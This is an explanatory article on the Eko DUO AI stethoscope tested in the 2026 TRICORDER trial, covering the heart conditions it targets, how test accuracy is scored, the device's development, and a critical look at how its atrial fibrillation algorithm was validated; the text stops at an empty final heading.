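# How the AI stethoscope in the January 2026 Lancet trial detects heart disease

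## The three heart conditions and how a test for them is judged

The Eko DUO is a digital stethoscope with a microphone and two electrodes, made by the Californian company Eko Health. A clinician holds it against the upper left edge of the breastbone for 15 seconds. It records the sounds of the heart as a waveform called a phonocardiogram, and the heart's electrical activity along one direction as a single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG). A phone app sends the recording to three algorithms on remote servers, and each returns a yes or no for one condition: a weakly pumping heart, the irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, or valve disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the device across 205 UK general practices, 96 of which received it.

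The three conditions overlap. For example, a leaking valve strains the heart muscle, which makes atrial fibrillation more likely. Doctors can treat all three but often find them only after an emergency hospital visit, Medcalf writes in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article for Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial.

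### What a heartbeat leaves in the recording

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles. The left ventricle pumps blood to the body. Each beat begins as an electrical impulse in the right atrium, which spreads across both atria, pauses, and then spreads through the ventricles. On an ECG this appears as a small bump as the atria activate (the P wave), a tall narrow spike as the ventricles activate (the QRS complex) and a broader hump as the ventricles recover (the T wave). The Eko DUO shows this sequence from one angle, compared with twelve on a standard hospital ECG.

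The normal heart sounds come from the heart's four valves. Two close as the ventricles start to squeeze, just after the QRS complex, and produce the first heart sound, the "lub". The other two close as the squeeze ends and produce the second, the "dub". A healthy adult heart is nearly silent between these sounds. At 72 beats a minute, a 15-second recording holds 18 beats.

Atrial fibrillation is the easiest of the three conditions to see on an ECG. The atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear, and impulses reach the ventricles irregularly, so the gap between QRS complexes keeps changing. Blood that lingers in the atria can clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the most important abnormal rhythm is obvious from the pulse, so an AI stethoscope has to beat an ordinary stethoscope plus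 a doctor's own intelligence. Extra beats can also make the pulse uneven, however, and an ECG helps distinguish them from atrial fibrillation. In many people atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and neither the pulse nor an ECG will reveal it between episodes.

The stethoscope detects valve disease mostly by sound. A valve that has stiffened and narrowed forces blood through a small opening at speed, and one that closes badly lets a jet of blood leak backwards. Either way, the flow becomes turbulent, and the vibration reaches the chest wall as a murmur, a whoosh between the normal heart sounds. The murmur's timing helps identify its source. A narrowed aortic valve, at the exit of the left ventricle, produces a murmur between the first and second heart sounds, while the ventricle is squeezing. If the same valve leaks, the murmur follows the second sound.

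A murmur does not prove valve disease. Blood can rush audibly through healthy valves, especially in children and pregnant women. Doctors call these murmurs innocent and those caused by a defect structural. A badly narrowed valve can also be quiet if the ventricle behind it is too weak to push much blood through. It therefore matters whether a positive result from an algorithm means a murmur or a diseased valve, and descriptions of the trial differ on this. In the protocol, which has the same main title as the Lancet paper, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) write of detecting murmurs, "a cardinal examination finding" in valve disease. The Lancet abstract describes the algorithm as predicting valve disease itself.

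A weakened left ventricle is much harder to spot. Scarred or stretched muscle can slow the electrical impulse and widen the QRS complex, change the height of the spike, or flatten the T wave. A large, slack ventricle sometimes adds a faint third heart sound as it fills. None of these signs is specific to a weak ventricle, and cardiologists do not read pumping strength off an ECG by eye. But in their review, *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez (2026) credit Attia and colleagues with first showing that an algorithm could accurately identify a weak ventricle from a twelve-lead ECG.

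### Heart failure is wider than a weak pump

The usual measure of pumping strength is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A ventricle that fills with 120 millilitres and ejects 70 has an ejection fraction of 58%, which is normal. A stretched ventricle might fill with 200 millilitres and eject the same 70, for an ejection fraction of 35%. A stiff ventricle might fill with only 90 millilitres and eject 54. Its ejection fraction of 60% looks normal, although the ventricle pumps less blood per beat than either of the others.

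Heart failure and a low ejection fraction are different things. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS), defines heart failure as a condition with symptoms, such as breathlessness, swollen ankles and fatigue. It then divides patients by ejection fraction, which is reduced at 40% or less, mildly reduced from 41% to 49%, and preserved at 50% or more. If the fraction is preserved, the diagnosis also requires structural signs such as a thickened ventricle wall. The Eko DUO's algorithm is built to find only the group at 40% or below. It can flag a person who has a weak ventricle but no symptoms, and so does not yet have heart failure. It can also correctly return "no" for a patient who is breathless from heart failure with a stiff ventricle.

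Treatment changes at the 40% line. NICE tells doctors to offer four kinds of medicine to patients with a reduced ejection fraction, but only to consider them for the mildly reduced group. For the preserved group, it suggests considering two.

About half of people admitted to hospital with heart failure don't have a reduced ejection fraction, the algorithm's target, and the share is probably a little lower among heart failure patients in general. *Prevention at the forefront* (BSH Nurse Forum Author Board, 2026), a report from the British Society for Heart Failure's annual meeting, gives the national audit's figure of half of admissions. *Contemporary epidemiology of hospitalised heart failure with reduced versus preserved ejection fraction* (Fletcher, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2025) followed 233,320 people in England who survived an admission between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 43.4% were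 classified as having a reduced fraction and 30.8% a preserved one, while the other 25.8% could not be classified. *Outcomes of heart failure with reduced, mildly reduced, or preserved ejection fraction* (Lund, Maggioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a European registry that also includes outpatients, in which 42% of patients had a mildly reduced or preserved fraction.

The mismatch carries over into the trial, whose main outcome was new diagnoses of heart failure of every type. Kelshiker and colleagues counted every type because GP records seldom state which one a patient has, so a count of the reduced group alone would have been artificially low. But this meant judging the device partly on cases that its algorithm could not be expected to detect.

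### From symptoms to an echocardiogram

In the UK, a general practitioner (GP) who suspects heart failure takes a history, examines the patient and orders a blood test for NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that heart muscle releases under strain. Under the NICE guideline, a level below 400 nanograms per litre means heart failure is less likely. A patient with a level between 400 and 2,000 should see a specialist and have an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, within six weeks, or within two weeks if the level is above 2,000.

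Obesity and several common heart drugs lower the level measured by the blood test, while kidney disease, lung disease and sepsis can raise it. The level also doesn't distinguish a reduced ejection fraction from a preserved one. That takes imaging, normally an echocardiogram, which is also the reference test for valve disease because it shows the valves opening and closing. A GP who hears a suspicious murmur can skip the blood test, since NICE advises referral for an echocardiogram, urgently if the murmur occurs as the heart squeezes and the patient has fainted on exertion. Doctors confirm atrial fibrillation with an ECG.

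The heart failure route is meant to be quick, but only 10% of patients complete it on time, according to the trial protocol by Kelshiker and colleagues. Many never start it and are diagnosed only after being admitted to hospital.

According to the trial protocol, 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses come only after an emergency admission, which is probably too high. *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care* (Lawson, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examined 412,173 new diagnoses in England and found that 46.8% of those in 2015–19 came during unplanned admissions, up from 33.9% in 2000–04. Lawson and colleagues counted planned admissions as outpatient diagnoses, and they suggest that gaps in GP data inflated the widely quoted older figure of 79%. The share seems higher in North West London, where the trial team planned to recruit most of its practices. *Survival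 and health economic outcomes in heart failure diagnosed at hospital admission* (Bächtiger, Kelshiker and colleagues, 2023) found that 68.2% of new diagnoses there in 2015–2020 were first recorded during a hospital stay. Only a fifth of those hospital patients had heart failure as their primary diagnosis, so many may have been admitted for something else.

These conditions are hard to diagnose partly because their symptoms are common. Breathlessness has dozens of causes, and NICE's *Heart failure* estimates that an average practice with 10,000 patients diagnoses about 17 new cases of chronic heart failure a year. Access to echocardiograms also varies from place to place. The UK government's *Cardiovascular disease (CVD) modern service framework (MSF)* (2026) acknowledges that the NHS Health Check, a routine screening for people aged 40 to 74, includes no NT-proBNP test. The framework's clinical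 co-chairs ask for simpler technology that non-specialists can use near patients' homes.

But a shortage of tests cannot be the whole explanation. Lawson and colleagues looked at 80,824 people diagnosed in 2015–19 whose GP records already held a warning sign, either a typical symptom or a prescription for a loop diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid. In the six months before diagnosis, only 12.5% had the blood test, which is cheap and widely available, and 52.3% had no record of the blood test, an echocardiogram or a specialist referral. The median gap between the first warning sign and the diagnosis was almost three years. Jerjes, El-Osta and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Signals and Diagnostic Pathways Before Incident Heart Failure*, caution against treating such gaps as proof of missed diagnoses, since breathlessness three years earlier may have had another cause. Even so, the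 low testing rate is a problem for any new device, because a 15-second recording could prompt a GP to order the blood test sooner only if the GP thinks to make the recording.

### Scoring a yes-or-no test

Imagine 100 patients, 10 of whom have a low ejection fraction according to an echocardiogram. An algorithm gives each of them a yes or a no, with these results:

| | Low ejection fraction | No low ejection fraction | Total |
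|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (yes) | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Cleared (no) | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 72 of 90, also 80%. A GP who sees a "yes" on the screen needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 8 of 26, or 31%. About two in three flags are false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

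The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. If only 2 of the 100 patients had a low ejection fraction, the same algorithm would flag about 20 of the other 98, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged patients would have the condition. Screening every patient who visits a surgery produces far more false alarms per true case than testing people who are already breathless. In the TRICORDER trial, clinicians decided which patients to test.

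When a condition is uncommon, even a useless test can have a high negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared people who don't have the condition. Here the value is 72 of 74, or 97%. A test that cleared all 100 patients would still score 90%, because only 10 of them have the condition.

An algorithm usually reaches each yes or no by comparing a continuous score with a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so one algorithm can have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes them all in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff, and the area beneath it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. If each of the 10 patients who have a low ejection fraction is paired with each of the 90 who do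 not, there are 900 pairs. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient with the condition has the higher score in 765 of them. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.85 for an AI stethoscope in a US study of low ejection fraction. This figure measures how well the scores rank patients, but not whether the manufacturer chose a sensible cutoff.

The Eko DUO also runs three such tests on one recording, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If each test had a specificity of 90% and their errors were unrelated, about 27 of every 100 people with none of the three conditions would get at least one "yes".

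## 2013 to 2017: a stethoscope that also records an ECG

In June 2017, Eko announced the DUO, a stethoscope that also recorded an ECG. A clinician had to interpret both signals; none of the three algorithms existed as a product yet. Eko's first device had recorded only sound.

### From a senior thesis to the DUO

Connor Landgraf was a biomedical engineering student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he interviewed cardiologists for his senior thesis and noticed how limited their stethoscopes were, according to Eko Health's online company history. Popular Science's *A smarter stethoscope* reports that he needed partners but didn't want to start a company with his closest friends in case it failed, so he asked around campus. He chose Tyler Crouch, a mechanical engineering student, and Jason Bellet, who studied business administration. Skydeck, the campus startup accelerator, supported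 the company, according to the university's announcement, *Startup's digital stethoscope green-lighted by FDA* (Medical Xpress, 2015). Landgraf became chief executive, Crouch ran technology and Bellet ran operations.

Eko gives 2013 as its founding year, and the Berkeley announcement of September 2015 describes the company as two years old. *Eko Devices*, an early profile on the investors' website Gust, gives April 2012, which may be when the project began. The profile describes a different product from the one Eko later sold. It was an attachment for an ordinary stethoscope that fed the sound into a phone through the headphone socket, and an app would then display possible diagnoses. Eko therefore planned automated diagnosis early on, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not clear its first algorithms until 2020.

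The Eko CORE, which the FDA cleared in 2015, was the first product to reach the market. A doctor could switch it between digital and ordinary acoustic listening. It sent heart sounds over Bluetooth to a phone app, which displayed them as a waveform, and the doctor could save the recording in the patient's electronic health record. Eko Devices reported in its launch announcement for the DUO, *New FDA-Cleared Smart Heart Monitor Keeps the Cardiologist a Heartbeat Away* (2017), that clinicians at more than 700 hospitals and health systems were using the CORE by mid-2017.

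A recording of sound alone is most useful for valve disease. The DUO added two electrodes to record an ECG as well. The FDA cleared it on May 19, 2017, under the name Eko Model E5, according to the copy of the agency's letter in Innolitics' *Eko Model E5 System (EME5), Eko DUO (K170874)*. (Innolitics is a consultancy that republishes FDA records.)

Doctors could use the DUO to examine patients in a clinic, but Eko also wanted them to prescribe it to people who already had heart disease. These patients would record themselves at home and send the results to a cardiologist, who might catch a decline before it led to another hospital stay. Eko said it was developing algorithms to warn patients and their doctors of such a decline. In the TRICORDER trial, GPs and their colleagues instead used the DUO on patients in the surgery to find undiagnosed heart disease.

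Eko calls the DUO the first combined digital stethoscope and single-lead ECG. It may have been the first stethoscope to record both signals, but it was not the first device to do so. A 2020 FDA record, republished by Innolitics as *Eko Analysis Software*, compares Eko's software with the AUDICOR 200, an older system from Inovise Medical that analysed heart sounds and ECG together and displayed the results on a laptop. Eko's contribution was to fit both sensors into a handheld instrument that doctors already knew how to use.

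The DUO also lost the CORE's acoustic mode, so it works only when switched on, according to Eko Health's support article *Best Practices for Audio and ECG Quality with the DUO* (2023). The protocol for the TRICORDER trial describes the DUO as working like a conventional stethoscope, with detachable tubing, but a GP can't listen through it if the battery is flat.

### One recording, step by step

The first-generation DUO is 12 centimetres long, 5 wide and less than 2 thick. The side that faces the patient has a diaphragm, which picks up sound, and two stainless steel electrodes. Both electrodes must touch bare skin. Thick hair, dry skin or a lot of body fat can spoil the ECG, and movement of the clinician's hand can disturb both the ECG and the sound, so Eko advises holding the device in the palm and pressing firmly.

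Eko has given inconsistent advice about preparing the skin. Its *Eko AI Validation White Paper* (2022) says that its devices need no gel or preparation time. But its *DUO User Manual* (2023) says that a good ECG depends on cleaning the contact area and using gel, and it recommends removing excess hair. A GP who did all this would spend far more than 15 seconds on the test.

The manual also warns against using the DUO on anyone with a pacemaker, but the main accuracy study in Britain included such patients. In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,050 people who were having echocardiograms in London. Of the 105 with a low ejection fraction, 16 had a pacemaker. The warning therefore excludes a fair number of people with weak ventricles, though most of them presumably already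 see a cardiologist.

The device measures the microphone signal 4,000 times a second, according to *Eko DUO*, a product page from the retailer Paramedic Shop. A digital recording can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 2,000 hertz (cycles per second), which matches the upper limit the retailer lists. The clinician can choose among four audio filters. "Bell" keeps 20 to 200 hertz and "diaphragm" keeps 100 to 500. They are named after the two sides of an ordinary stethoscope head, where the bell is better for low sounds and the diaphragm for higher ones. The other two filters cover wider ranges.

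The ECG changes more slowly than the sound, so 500 samples a second are enough. A QRS complex of normal width lasts about 100 milliseconds and spans about 50 samples. One filter removes drift slower than 0.01 hertz, and another removes interference from mains electricity, at 50 hertz in Britain and 60 in the United States. A data sheet for the second-generation DUO from Girodmedical, a French supplier, gives the same sampling rates and ECG filters. At these rates, a 15-second recording consists of 60,000 sound values and 7,500 ECG values.

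The DUO streams both signals over Bluetooth to an app, which displays them as they arrive. In the TRICORDER trial, clinicians installed the app on their own phones, and the trial team paired every clinician's phone with every DUO in the practice. Practices with poor Wi-Fi and mobile coverage in their consulting rooms could not take part, because the analysis does not run on the phone. Without an internet connection, the app can display a recording but not save it.

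The app uploads the sound and the ECG to Eko's cloud as .WAV audio files. According to the FDA's (2025) summary of a newer Eko program, the files go into storage that Eko rents from Amazon, and an analysis server fetches them on request, runs the algorithms and sends the results back for the app to display. Kelshiker and colleagues report that neither the stethoscope nor the phone keeps any of the data. The algorithms need at least 15 seconds of recording, and results usually arrive within 5 seconds of the end, according to Eko Health's *Take a recording with the Eko App*. The analysis is optional and comes with a paid plan.

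### The quality check

Separate software checks whether the recording is clean enough before the algorithms give a result. For the ECG check in the London study, the developers trained a neural network on traces that people had labelled for quality, then compared its ratings with the votes of three cardiologists. If a trace fails, the user sees a message such as "Poor ECG Signal" instead of a yes or no. Heart sounds go through a similar check.

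Bachtiger and colleagues allowed only one attempt at each position on the body. At the best position, 979 of the 1,050 patients (93%) had a usable ECG. In the larger US dataset that Eko submitted to the FDA for its low ejection fraction tool, the ECG was too poor to use in 307 of 3,456 recordings (9%), according to the agency's summary on Innolitics.

Published accuracy figures usually leave out failed recordings, so they slightly overstate how well the test would work if a doctor tried it on everyone. In London, for example, 99 of the 105 patients with a low ejection fraction had a usable ECG at the best position, and the algorithm flagged 84 of them. Its sensitivity was therefore 85% among patients with usable recordings, but 80% among all 105. A GP can repeat a failed recording, which would detect some of the patients missed the first time.

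The check also doesn't detect whether the device is in the right place. Bachtiger and colleagues note that the low ejection fraction algorithm produces a prediction from any clean ECG, whatever the device's position or angle. A clinician who holds it in the wrong place could therefore get a normal-looking answer and no warning.

### Why the angle of the device matters

At any moment during a heartbeat, part of the heart muscle is electrically active and part is at rest. Together they act roughly like an arrow in the chest, with a length (the strength of the signal) and a direction. Two electrodes measure only the part of the arrow that lies along the line between them. If the arrow has length M and makes an angle θ with that line, the height of the trace is M × cos θ. An arrow along the line gives the full height, one at 60 degrees gives half, and one at a right angle gives nothing. If the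 clinician turns the device 180 degrees, the trace is upside down.

In a healthy heart, the arrow points mostly downwards and to the patient's left while the ventricles activate. Lead II of a hospital ECG measures along nearly the same diagonal, from the right arm to the left leg, and so usually has a tall QRS complex and clear P waves. Lead I runs horizontally from one arm to the other. Bachtiger and colleagues chose five ways of holding the DUO, four of them at the places where doctors normally listen to the valves, to capture the heart from a range of directions:

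| Position | How the patient or clinician held the DUO | Usable ECGs, of 1,050 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic (upper right edge of the breastbone) | Angled to the left | 80.6% |
| Pulmonary (upper left edge of the breastbone) | Angled to the left; most like lead II | 93.2% |
| Tricuspid (lower left edge of the breastbone) | Vertical | 90.1% |
| Mitral (over the tip of the heart) | Horizontal | 92.2% |
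| Handheld | One thumb on each electrode; lead I | 87.2% |

The handheld trace is lead I because the thumbs connect the electrodes to the two arms, which is where a hospital machine measures it. The researchers could not attempt this position with 44 patients, some of whom could not hold the device because of a stroke. The trace from the pulmonary position matches lead II less closely. The DUO's electrodes are a few centimetres apart and almost on top of the heart, so the nearest muscle affects the trace more than it would with electrodes on the limbs.

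The effect of a small error in the angle depends on where the arrow points. If the device lines up with the arrow, turning it by 20 degrees shrinks the trace by only 6%. If the device starts at 60 degrees to the arrow, turning it 20 degrees further away shrinks the trace by about two thirds. Bachtiger and colleagues acknowledge that their 15 operators will have placed and angled the device differently. They did not test whether a second recording of the same patient would give the same result.

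The trial team told clinicians to use the pulmonary position, where the low ejection fraction algorithm had also been most accurate. This choice was based on ECG evidence, but the best position for an ECG is not the best place to hear every valve. The murmur of a narrowed aortic valve is usually loudest on the other side of the breastbone, and the murmur of a leaking mitral valve (between the left atrium and left ventricle) is usually loudest near the tip of the heart. A single 15-second recording is therefore a compromise, whereas recording all five positions took Bachtiger and colleagues about two minutes per patient.

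### What one lead loses

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads. Six show the heart's electrical activity in a vertical plane, as if from the front, and the other six in a horizontal plane, as if from above. With one lead, a doctor can't tell whether a small QRS complex comes from a weak signal or from a strong one that runs across the line between the electrodes, because a single height can't determine both M and θ. Damage from a heart attack may also be confined to one wall of the heart and show up in only a few of the twelve leads, so a normal-looking trace from the DUO does not rule it out.

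Using a single lead affects rhythm analysis least. The gaps between QRS complexes are the same from every direction, so one lead is enough to show that they are irregular, as long as the complexes are visible. P waves are smaller and more easily lost in the noise if the lead's angle is unfavourable.

The loss is harder to judge for a low ejection fraction, since nobody knows exactly which features of the ECG the algorithm depends on. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had built its original model for all twelve leads. It made the stethoscope version by retraining a similar network on single leads from the same hospital recordings. Because the network learned from hospital electrodes, its developers had to hope that a trace from the stethoscope's two electrodes on the chest would look similar enough. This is another reason it matters that the trace from the pulmonary position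 resembles lead II.

### What sound and ECG add to each other

The ECG marks the start of each beat, which helps to show when in the beat a sound occurs. At a slow heart rate, a listener can easily tell this by ear. At 72 beats a minute, a beat lasts 833 milliseconds, and the gap between the "lub" and the "dub" is clearly shorter than the gap before the next "lub". At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds and the two gaps are nearly equal. A listener can then confuse the two sounds, and so confuse a murmur that occurs while the ventricles squeeze with one that occurs while they fill. An ECG recorded alongside the sound helps to identify the "lub", which comes just after the QRS complex.

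The two signals together also give the time from the start of the QRS complex to the first heart sound, which neither can provide alone. The software that the FDA cleared in 2020 calculates this interval, known as the electromechanical activation time. During it, the ventricle receives its electrical signal and builds up enough pressure to shut the valve between it and the atrium, which tends to take longer when the ventricle is weak.

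Eko's first algorithms made little use of the combination of ECG and sound. In the 2020 software, the atrial fibrillation algorithm analysed only the ECG and the murmur algorithm analysed only the sound. The low ejection fraction algorithm in the London study used only the first 10 seconds of the ECG, although the DUO had also recorded sound. At this stage, the main benefit of having both sensors was that the clinician had to hold the device against the chest only once.

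Later versions combine the signals more. Eko's newer murmur software can take an ECG as well as the sound, and the low ejection fraction tool that the FDA cleared in 2024 analyses heart sounds alongside the ECG, which Bachtiger and colleagues had suggested might improve accuracy. An ECG helps to time the heart sounds, but the murmur software can also time them without one. In 96 recordings that cardiologists marked for the FDA's 2025 review, the newest version found 98.6% of the first heart sounds and 94.8% of the second heart sounds.

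### Who made what, and who profits

Eko Devices, later renamed Eko Health, made the stethoscope, the app and the cloud service, as well as the algorithms for murmurs and atrial fibrillation. It also collected recordings from its customers. The number of recordings rose from about 15,000 in 2017 to about 4 million in 2023, according to *The State of AI in Commercial Products*, a set of slides by an Eko vice president, Blumenthal (2023). He calls this the largest dataset of heart and lung sounds for developing AI.

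The low ejection fraction algorithm came from the Mayo Clinic, which owns the code and licenses it to Eko. Mayo and Paul Friedman, the head of its cardiology department in Rochester, Minnesota, both have a financial interest in the technology. Eko discloses these interests at the end of its press release *FDA Clears First AI to Aid Heart Failure Detection During Routine Check-Ups* (2024), in which Friedman praises the tool. The release also lists Mayo among Eko's investors. Mayo says it will spend any revenue on its non-profit work in patient care, education and research.

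Researchers at Imperial College London carried out both the 2022 accuracy study and the TRICORDER trial, with public money. In the accuracy study, they declared no competing interests and had no access to Mayo's code or data. For the trial, Kelshiker and colleagues state that Eko had no part in the design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Imperial's results are therefore less open to commercial bias than the company's own. But the two papers share several authors, including Bächtiger, Kelshiker and the senior author, Nicholas Peters, so the people who ran the trial had already published a favourable study of the device. In their trial protocol, they refer to "established confidence for the technology 'working'" and concentrate on whether practices would adopt it.

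The tool that the FDA cleared in 2024 differs from the one Imperial tested in London, so Eko's press release overstates the case when it presents the London study as an independent validation of the cleared tool. The London algorithm used only the ECG, while the 2024 tool also analyses sound. The original Mayo model behind the London algorithm was trained on 35,970 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, and Eko says that the 2024 tool's training data included more than 100,000 pairs. Because the algorithms run in the cloud, Eko can replace one without changing the stethoscope. The TRICORDER protocol lists newer Eko hardware and software among the changes that the trial's steering committee could make partway through.

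## 2018 to 2020: detecting atrial fibrillation from a 15-second ECG

In January 2020 the FDA cleared Eko's first two disease-detecting algorithms, one for atrial fibrillation and one for murmurs. Eko's *FDA clears AFib and heart murmur detection algorithms* reported 99% sensitivity and 97% specificity for the atrial fibrillation algorithm. It did not mention that the algorithm failed to classify about a quarter of the recordings in the test Eko had submitted to the FDA.

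### Uneven gaps and no regular P wave

Doctors call the normal rhythm sinus rhythm, after the sinus node, a small patch of tissue in the right atrium that starts each beat at a fairly steady rate. In atrial fibrillation, the regular P waves are missing. The gaps between QRS complexes vary without a pattern because hundreds of disorganised impulses a minute reach the junction between the atria and the ventricles, and only some get through, at unpredictable moments.

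These two invented examples, in milliseconds, show the difference in the gaps:

| Rhythm | Six gaps in a row | Average gap | Average change from one gap to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 840, 820, 830, 850, 840, 820 | 833 | 16 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 640, 980, 710, 1,120, 560, 990 | 833 | 402 |

Both hearts beat 72 times a minute, but the length of the gap between beats changes more from one gap to the next in the heart with atrial fibrillation. A simple program could report atrial fibrillation whenever the average change exceeded, say, 100 milliseconds.

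But that program would make mistakes. Suppose a person in sinus rhythm has one early extra beat followed by a pause, so the gaps are 830, 830, 500, 1,160, 830 and 850 milliseconds. The average change is 268 milliseconds, far above the cutoff, although only one beat is out of place. P waves help here, because the normal beats on either side still have them.

Commercial devices face the same problem. KardiaMobile, a small ECG recorder held with the fingers of both hands, checks a 30-second trace for uneven gaps between heartbeats, according to the trial protocol *Mobile phones in cryptogenic strOke patients Bringing sIngle Lead ECGs*. *Enhancing Healthcare Access*, a review of smartphone apps for rhythm screening, reports that KardiaMobile's software can mistake extra beats for atrial fibrillation or leave them unclassified.

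### A neural network with four possible results

Eko's algorithm is a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following a rule someone wrote. It uses only the ECG. Eko's *Artificial Intelligence Validation White Paper* (2022) lists convolutional neural networks among the company's methods, so the rhythm algorithm is probably one of these.

A convolutional neural network slides many small filters, each a short list of weights, along the waveform. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the ECG values beneath them and adds up the results. A filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 gives 0 on a flat stretch with the values 3, 3 and 3, but 10 on a spike with the values 0, 5 and 0. Later layers combine these outputs into longer patterns, which might include a spike with no bump before it or a run of uneven gaps. The last layer produces a score for each possible rhythm. During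 training, software adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels on the example recordings. The developers don't have to program the network to detect P waves, so they can't assume that it uses them.

In its March 2022 user manual, Eko lists four possible results: normal sinus rhythm, possible atrial fibrillation, unclassified ECG and poor-quality ECG. "Unclassified" is meant for a rhythm that is neither sinus rhythm nor atrial fibrillation. If a clinician keeps getting an unclassified or poor-quality result, Eko advises diagnosing the rhythm another way. Separate software, which does not use a neural network, measures the heart rate and warns if it is below 50 or above 100 beats a minute.

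The manual says that Eko trained and tested the software on a limited number of ECG angles, which it does not specify, and warns that other angles may give less accurate results. It also says not to use the software on obese patients. Obesity makes atrial fibrillation more likely, so this restriction excludes many of the people a GP might want to test.

Eko has disclosed little about the algorithm's design. Its white paper and its summary for the FDA omit how many layers the network has, how many recordings it was trained on, who labelled those recordings, and the score at which it reports atrial fibrillation. An outside researcher therefore could not rebuild the algorithm or check whether its training included enough patients with extra beats, and could judge it only by testing it.

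### The 2020 test

For the FDA, Eko tested its algorithm on 732 15-second recordings that it had made with the DUO on 139 adults. Of these patients, 54.7% were women and about 80% were white. The algorithm classified 544 recordings (74.3%) as either normal or atrial fibrillation. Among these, its sensitivity was 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%) and its specificity was 96.2%, according to the FDA record on Innolitics.

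The summary does not give the number of recordings with atrial fibrillation, but we can estimate it from the confidence interval for sensitivity, which narrows as that number grows. With a perfect score, a lower limit of 93.8% corresponds to about 58 recordings.

The 100% result is encouraging but much less certain than it looks, because these 58 recordings came from far fewer people. Eko made about five recordings per patient, and the algorithm classified about four of them. If the same was true for patients with atrial fibrillation, there were only about 15 such patients. Several recordings of one person are not independent tests, because a heart that produces one clear trace will probably produce others. If the algorithm had been right about 15 out of 15 independent patients, the lower limit would be about 78%.

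Eko's white paper gives a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.9%, which match the rounded figures in the announcement. The confidence interval for the sensitivity implies that the algorithm missed one of about 94 recordings with atrial fibrillation, so Eko seems to have used a larger set of recordings than the one in the FDA summary. The white paper also reports that the algorithm scored above 95% on both measures on a public database of ECGs from a Boston hospital, though those ECGs were recorded with ordinary electrodes rather than a stethoscope.

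The DUO recordings in the white paper came from patients at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, and at a heart clinic in Los Alamitos, California. Eko did not train the algorithm on any of the test recordings. But Northwestern also helped build the algorithms, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears AI algorithms for detecting AFib, heart murmurs*. If the same staff at the same clinics also made the training recordings, the test would have been easier than one in a new setting.

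Atrial fibrillation was also common in the FDA test, at about 11% of the classified recordings. At that rate, roughly three quarters of the recordings the algorithm flagged were true cases. If a GP instead tested 1,000 people, 20 of whom had atrial fibrillation during the recording, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean flagging all 20 and 37 others, so only about a third of the flagged people would have the condition.

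### The recordings without an answer

The published sensitivity and specificity exclude the 188 recordings that the algorithm did not classify. Eko does not say how many of these were too noisy and how many had an unclear rhythm, or how many showed atrial fibrillation. If it was as common among them as among the rest, they included about 20 cases. The accuracy in practice would then depend on what the clinician did next:

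| Treatment of recordings without an answer | Atrial fibrillation caught | Other recordings cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published figures | 58 of 58 (100%) | 468 of 486 (96%) |
| Treated as normal | 58 of 78 (74%) | 636 of 654 (97%) |
| Followed up as if positive | 78 of 78 (100%) | 468 of 654 (72%) |

A GP who ignores these results misses a quarter of the cases, but ordering a hospital ECG for every such patient creates a lot of extra work. Repeating the recording is a sensible first step, though some recordings remain inconclusive. In a study of KardiaMobile in Ethiopia, *Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening*, the software gave a conclusive result for 78.4% of 1,500 people at the first attempt and 86.7% after repeats. Cardiologists found atrial fibrillation in three of the inconclusive traces.

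The cardiologists in that study could interpret 97% of the first traces, so a person can often interpret traces that the software cannot. GPs are less reliable. Eko's white paper cites a 2007 study by Mant and colleagues in which GPs reading a single chest lead detected atrial fibrillation in 85% of the traces that showed it and correctly ruled it out in 86% of the others. Eko uses these figures to argue that its algorithm outperforms doctors, but the comparison is unfair if the algorithm could skip difficult recordings and the GPs could not.

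Eko has since published a much lower figure for the older software. *EFAST Algorithm*, an Eko support page, lists its sensitivity for atrial fibrillation as 73.1%, compared with 94.7% for the successor that the FDA cleared in 2025. Eko does not explain how it measured the 73.1%. Perhaps it counted unclassified recordings as misses, which would fit the 74% in the table, or used recordings from a different stethoscope. The lower figure matters because the DUO doesn't work with the new software and still uses the old version.

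### Only one irregular rhythm

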